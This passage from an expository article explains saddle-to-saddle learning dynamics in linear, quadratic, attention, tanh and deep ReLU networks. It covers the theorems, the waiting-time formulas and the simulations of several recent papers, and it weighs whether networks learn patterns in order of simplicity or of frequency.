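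- In ReLU and linear networks, the incoming weights can be a multiple of an existing unit's (a positive multiple for ReLUs).
- In linear networks, they can be any combination of the existing units' incoming weights.

Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered the first two constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues' simulated networks visited only saddles of the last three kinds.

The best solution of a narrow network is therefore also a critical point of a wider one. If the narrow network can't fit the data, this point is a saddle when the networks are linear. When they are nonlinear, it is a saddle under mild conditions, but otherwise it can be a local minimum, where training would stop.

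A second theorem describes the paths between these points. Two units with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow. Likewise, a unit with zero weights stays at zero, proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and linearly dependent units in a linear network stay dependent. Each relation defines an invariant manifold on which a narrower network could compute the same function. A small perturbation that breaks exactly one relation gives the network one more effective unit, and gradient flow then carries it to a critical point of that larger effective width. Both theorems hold for any training data and for single layers of deep networks.

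One of the paper's simulations shows this in a ReLU network with two training examples. The input (1, 0.5) should give 1, and the input (−1, 2) should give −1. A single ReLU unit can't fit both, because its contribution always has the sign of its outgoing weight. From small starting weights, some units turn towards the first input and others towards the second. Their growth rates are proportional to the lengths of the inputs, 1.12 and 2.24, so the second group grows twice as fast. The inputs are at right angles, so a unit that points along the second input doesn't respond to the first. The network fits the second example, its loss plateaus at half the initial value, and then it fits the first. Among the 50 hidden units, the large incoming weight vectors all lie on one ray during the plateau and on two rays at the end.

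The two theorems don't explain why training from random weights would break only one relation at a time. That requires something to grow much faster than everything else. In a two-layer linear network, this difference in growth comes from the data, which make the strongest mode outgrow the others in every hidden unit at once. In other networks, it comes from differences between the units themselves.

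### How one unit gets ahead

The hidden units of a quadratic network square their inputs, so the output is a sum of terms v(u·x)². Near the origin, v grows in proportion to the square of the incoming weights, and u grows in proportion to v times itself. The simplest equation with this kind of growth is

dv/dt = v²,

with the solution

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

This grows slowly for a long time and then becomes infinite at time 1/v₀. (In the real network, the shrinking error stops the growth before that.)

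Two units that start at 0.001 and 0.0008 and grow according to dv/dt = v² would become infinite at times 1,000 and 1,250. The first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 1/(1,250 − 999), or about 0.004. With exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

| Second unit's start, relative to the first | Exponential growth | dv/dt = v², first starts at 0.001 | dv/dt = v², first starts at 0.000001 |
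| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.000099 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0089 | 0.0000090 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0040 | 0.0000040 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 |

(The last three columns give the size of the second unit when the first reaches 1.)

If the ratio of the two units' starting sizes is fixed, the second unit's size at this moment is nearly proportional to the starting scale ε. Directions separate less sharply, because in that case the remainder shrinks only as ε raised to a power below one. A quadratic unit's contribution is a product of three weights, so the units compete like linear pathways with three weight matrices each.

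Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding result for the full early equations of a quadratic network with one output. When one unit's weights reach order one, the other units' weights are still of order ε. They reduce each unit to a single equation and then estimate the sizes of the terms, so they don't obtain explicit constants. As the table shows, the constant multiplying ε can be large when two units start almost equal.

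It also assumes that the matrix of correlations between the output and the products of the inputs has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The paper's example of a quadratic network doesn't satisfy this condition, because its target is x₁² + x₂² with independent Gaussian inputs, which makes the matrix four times the identity. The simulated network still learned in two stages, so the condition isn't necessary for staged learning. At the plateau, the best map for a single unit is (4/3)(u·x)², where u is a vector of length one, and a third of the initial loss remains.

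Gissin and colleagues saw no such stages in their quadratic networks trained with squared loss. The singular values rose together. The hidden units in these networks had no trainable outgoing weights. Without these weights, a unit's incoming weights grow exponentially near the origin, and small differences between units stay small.

### Linear attention

In each head of an attention layer, "key" and "query" weights determine how much one position in a sequence matters to another, and "value" weights determine what the head passes on. Standard attention normalizes the importance scores with a softmax function. Linear attention omits this step, so a linear attention head is also a product of three sets of weights.

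Zhang and colleagues trained a linear attention layer with ten heads to do linear regression from examples in a sequence. Each sequence had its own random vector w and contained 32 inputs x with their correct outputs w·x, followed by one more input for which the layer had to predict w·x. The inputs had two coordinates, and each head had only one key vector k and one query vector q. Such a head can sum the example outputs weighted by k·x and multiply the sum by q·x for the last input, which estimates w along a single direction. The full task therefore needs two heads. The layer first learned to use one head, then its loss plateaued until it began to use a second.

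In further simulations, extra heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, while extra hidden units had little effect on the three-mode linear networks described earlier. A larger random sample typically has a larger maximum and smaller gaps between its top values. For 10 draws from a standard Gaussian, the two largest are typically about 1.54 and 1.00, and for 100 draws they are about 2.51 and 2.15. Suppose each unit follows dv/dt = v², starting from 0.001 times its draw. With 10 units, the one with the largest draw diverges at time 650, and the next diverges 349 later. With 100 units, these waits fall to 399 and 67. This model leaves out the first unit's effect on the second, but it shows why both waits shrink.

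The second test made all three modes equally strong. In the linear networks, this had left only the plateau at the origin. In linear attention, the later plateaus became shorter but didn't disappear, because the heads still started with different weights. Yedi Zhang and others had earlier found stages in linear attention with equal eigenvalues but could not explain them. Both results appear only as loss curves, but they are fairly convincing because the predictions for the two architectures were opposite.

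The stages also depend on whether one attention head can do the whole task. If a head has a single full matrix instead of separate key and query weights, one head is enough, and there are no later saddles for training to pass through.

The two mechanisms produce trained networks that use their hidden units differently. When directions separate, every mode is spread over all hidden units, whereas when units separate, a few units compute the network's output and the weights of the rest stay near zero, so removing the rest has little effect.

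### Why tanh networks can leave the path

For other activation functions, Zhang and colleagues look at the first nonzero term in the expansion around zero weights. If that term is linear, directions should separate at first, and if it is quadratic, units should separate instead. Because tanh(z) is close to z for small z, a tanh network starts like a linear one, and its weights become nearly rank one.

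Rank-one weights stay rank one in a linear network but not in a tanh network. Suppose one unit has exactly twice the weights of another. When the smaller unit's total input is 0.01, the units' outputs have a ratio of 2 to within 0.01 percent, so their outgoing weights also grow in that ratio. When the smaller unit's total input is 1, the outputs are 0.76 and 0.96, a ratio of only 1.27. The units are no longer proportional after the next step, and nothing drives the network towards a saddle with one effective unit.

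In a simulation with 50 tanh units and a target made from two such units, the weights lined up as predicted before the first drop in the loss, but the theory doesn't cover what happened after that. Networks with the activation function z·tanh(z), which behaves like z² near zero, did go through a plateau with one large unit. Tanh networks may still learn in stages, as they did in the 2013 simulation of Saxe and colleagues, but invariant manifolds don't explain those stages.

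The parts of the framework differ in how well they are established:

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow solutions are critical points of wide networks, and relations between units persist | Theorems, including for deep networks |
| The strongest directions outgrow the rest near the origin of a two-layer linear network | Theorem about the linearized equations |
| One quadratic unit outgrows the rest near the origin | Estimate of sizes, for one output |
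| Training then follows the manifolds from saddle to saddle | Heuristic argument with simulations |
| Deep and ReLU networks, and units with higher powers, separate in the same ways | Conjecture |

Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In diagonal linear networks it doesn't, because past errors also affect which feature the network learns next.

In 2025, Daniel Kunin and colleagues described the same stages with an algorithm called Alternating Gradient Flows. As Rawal and DeWeese describe it, the algorithm splits the training of a two-layer network from small weights into slow periods, when features align, and short periods, when their weights grow rapidly. It resembles greedy low-rank learning and predicts when each feature appears, in which order, and how much it lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues present their manifolds as a reason gradient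 descent behaves like Alternating Gradient Flows.

### Leaving the origin in deep ReLU networks

A ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss of a deep ReLU network has no Taylor expansion at the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) instead use the fact that, in a network with N weight matrices, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᴺ. The direction of the weight vector then follows its own gradient flow, and the vector's length affects only the pace. Once the direction settles, training only lengthens the vector. They call such a direction an escape direction.

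Let c be the length of the weight vector, relative to a reference vector with squared length N. Along an escape direction with speed s, and with τ = 1,

dc/dt = s c^(N − 1).

For N = 2 this is exponential growth, and for N of 3 or more the wait is about 1/((N − 2) s c₀^(N − 2)). These are the waiting times of an aligned mode in a deep linear network. (The paper's printed formula for the length has an extra constant factor, because it mixes two ways of scaling the reference vector.)

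The main theorem of Bantzis and colleagues describes the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, counted from the input, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

8x/(1 − x), where x = C/√ℓ.

The constant C equals R√(2 ln R), where R is the size of the data divided by the speed s. The size of the data is the square root of the summed squared inputs times the square root of the summed squared loss gradients at zero output. The same bound limits the effect of the ReLUs, so deep layers become nearly linear as well as nearly rank one.

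The theorem's constants make it informative only for extremely deep networks, because the bound is below 100 percent only for ℓ above 81C². For the four-item data, a chain of positive units achieves a speed of √7, so R is at most 2.62, and the bound might start to have any effect only around layer 1,070. The theorem supports a trend with depth, but it gives no usable estimate for a network with ten or a hundred layers. It also covers only the fastest direction, and gradient flow might settle in a slower one.

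The early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues construct a small data set for which, in the fastest escape, the first weight matrix has rank two and the later ones have rank one. In deep linear networks and networks with smooth activation functions, every layer has rank one at this stage.

They therefore propose measuring simplicity by bottleneck rank instead. For a piecewise linear function, this is the smallest number of values that must pass between two parts of the computation. A function can transform its input in complicated ways and still have bottleneck rank one if it reduces the input to a single number at some point. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks move through saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, but prove results only about the first escape from a saddle.

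### The first escape with smooth activation functions

Rawal and DeWeese's law, in which the number of small layers determines how the wait grows, holds for deep nonlinear networks that have one output and train by gradient flow on the squared loss. The activation function must be smooth, pass through the origin and have a positive slope there. Tanh meets these conditions, as do GELU and SiLU, which are common in transformers.

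In a linear network, the difference between the squared weights of neighbouring layers never changes. In a nonlinear network it does change, at a rate that depends on

zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where σ is the activation function and z a unit's total input. For linear units and ReLUs this is zero. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1. Rawal and DeWeese prove that such small violations don't add up to much before the network leaves the origin. The small layers therefore grow together, almost as they would in a linear network.

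The data affect the waiting time mainly through

Γ = ‖E[yx]‖,

the length of the average of the input times the correct output. The wait is proportional to 1/Γ if the other properties of the problem stay within fixed bounds. When several nonlinear features make up the target, their contributions to this average add as vectors and can cancel. For white inputs and two equally strong features at an angle θ, Γ is proportional to cos(θ/2). Turning the features from 90 to 170 degrees apart makes the wait about eight times longer, although neither feature has become weaker.

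A network with one output first grows along a single vector, the average E[yx], so several features don't produce several escapes. If two features are at right angles and have coefficients of 2 and 1, the network's overlaps with them grow together in a ratio of 2 to 1. Separate stages may follow when the network fits the nonlinear part of the target, but the theory doesn't cover that part of training. It also makes no prediction when E[yx] is zero, as it is for the target x₁² + x₂², where positive and negative inputs cancel in the average.

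The experiments fit one free constant to a single condition, then use it to predict waiting times in the others. In a test over 18 conditions, Γ predicted these times with an average error of 0.8 percent. The overall size of the target's linear part gave an error of 10 percent, and measures that ignored the angles between features gave errors of 38 to 49 percent.

Rawal and DeWeese repeated the test with images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inputs. A constant set using one MNIST condition also gave close predictions for CIFAR-10, for other starting scales and for several artificial targets. With class labels as targets, they set the constant again and found similar agreement. With two to five small layers, the waits grew as predicted after they calibrated once for each number of layers. Replacing gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent or small random batches made little difference.

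These are strong results for a nonlinear theory on real inputs, but they concern only one plateau. The units are nearly linear during it, which is why a theory of linear networks applies so well.

### Plateaus in more realistic networks

Zhang and colleagues measured later plateaus and the rank of the weights in networks trained on real images. They trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two MNIST digits apart, using batches of 64 images and one output per digit. The loss fell in two steps. One singular value of the first weight matrix rose at each step, and the third-largest stayed close to zero, so the matrix had a rank of about one after the first step and about two after the second.

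The middle plateau was longer for digits that are hard to distinguish. With one output per digit, the stronger mode for a pair of similar digits is roughly their shared average image, which raises both outputs. The weaker mode is roughly the difference between their average images. For the digits 3 and 5, the mode strengths that set the two waiting times in the linear network were 4.62 and 1.38. For 0 and 1, they were 4.20 and 3.90.

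The printed values for 0 and 8 are both 5.21, probably because the calculation uses the wrong saddle. It first removes the output direction that explains most of the targets, but a network leaves the origin along the direction of strongest correlation. The comparison with 3 and 5 is easier to trust, because the remaining strength there is clearly the weak one.

The starting weights in this experiment had a standard deviation of 0.000001. A common choice is one over the square root of the number of inputs, which for 784 inputs is 0.036, about 36,000 times larger. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus and keep training further from the saddles. With starting weights of intermediate size, the network still learned roughly from simple to complex, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out learning in that order.

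Most modern deep networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its own output or to the output of a later layer. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with four weight matrices that had either no skip connection or one that skipped one or two layers. Both linear and ReLU networks learned faster when more layers were skipped. The weights of the skipped layers can stay near zero while the others grow, so a network that skips two of its four layers at first learns like a two-layer network.

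If every layer starts at 0.01 and a mode has strength 1, the equation for c gives a wait of about 4.6 with two growing layers, 99 with three and 5,000 with four. Transformers have skip connections around every block, so they are unlikely to have the very long waits of plain deep networks.

There is some evidence that larger models also learn in stages. Rawal and DeWeese cite James Simon and colleagues (2023) and Alexander Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who observed stepwise loss curves as they varied the starting weights or how strongly features change. The curves appeared in residual networks that learned without labels, in convolutional image classifiers and in vision transformers. The theory predicts such curves, but a step in the loss doesn't show that the network was near a saddle or that its rank increased.

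Aditya Varre and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that learn to predict the next symbol from the last few. Solutions that use fewer of those symbols are nearly stationary points, which fits the idea that training slows near simpler solutions. These near-stationary points come from this particular task as well as from the number of attention heads.

Zhang and colleagues mention another possible sign of staged learning. Large transformers keep their performance after losing up to half of their deeper layers and training a little further, so networks with skip connections may start using whole layers one at a time. But we can't tell from a finished model when each layer learned. A layer that is easy to remove may have been useful earlier in training, or may duplicate what other layers do.

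### Simple patterns or frequent ones

The number of effective units rises from saddle to saddle in these models, but simplicity need not determine the order in which a network learns patterns. The patterns it learns early may just be the most frequent ones in its training data.

The theory of linear networks supports this objection, because a mode's strength grows when its pattern occurs more often. If the inputs are one-hot and the items share no properties, an item that occurs n times per pass and has k properties has a mode of strength n√k. An item seen ten times with one property and an item seen twice with 25 properties therefore both have modes of strength 10. With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the network half-learns them at times 0.35 and 0.43. The two items are equally simple in rank, since each takes one mode, and the first item's higher frequency makes up for its having fewer properties.

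A network can also learn a frequent pattern before a rarer one that is simpler. Suppose ten items occur 100 times each, an eleventh occurs once, and each item has one property of its own. The modes for the ten frequent items are equally strong, so the network learns all ten together and goes straight from rank zero to rank ten. It learns the rare item last, even though that item needs only one mode.

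The number of units limits which maps are possible at each stage, but it doesn't determine which one the network learns. For the four items, six maps contain exactly two of the modes, counting tied modes separately, and only one of these combines the two strongest. For linear networks in general, Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of saddle as an open problem. The averages that drive learning in linear attention and in Rawal and DeWeese's networks also give frequent examples more weight.

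The two explanations are especially hard to separate in sequence tasks. A two-symbol context occurs at least as often as any three-symbol context that contains it, so a transformer that learns to predict from short contexts first may do so because they are simpler, more frequent or both. An experiment to separate the explanations would have to make the complex pattern more common than the simple one.

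Frequency alone doesn't explain the order either. In the MNIST experiment, the two digits in each pair are about equally common, and every pair needs two effective units. The middle plateau still lasts much longer for 3 and 5 than for 0 and 1, because the average images of 3 and 5 are so similar.
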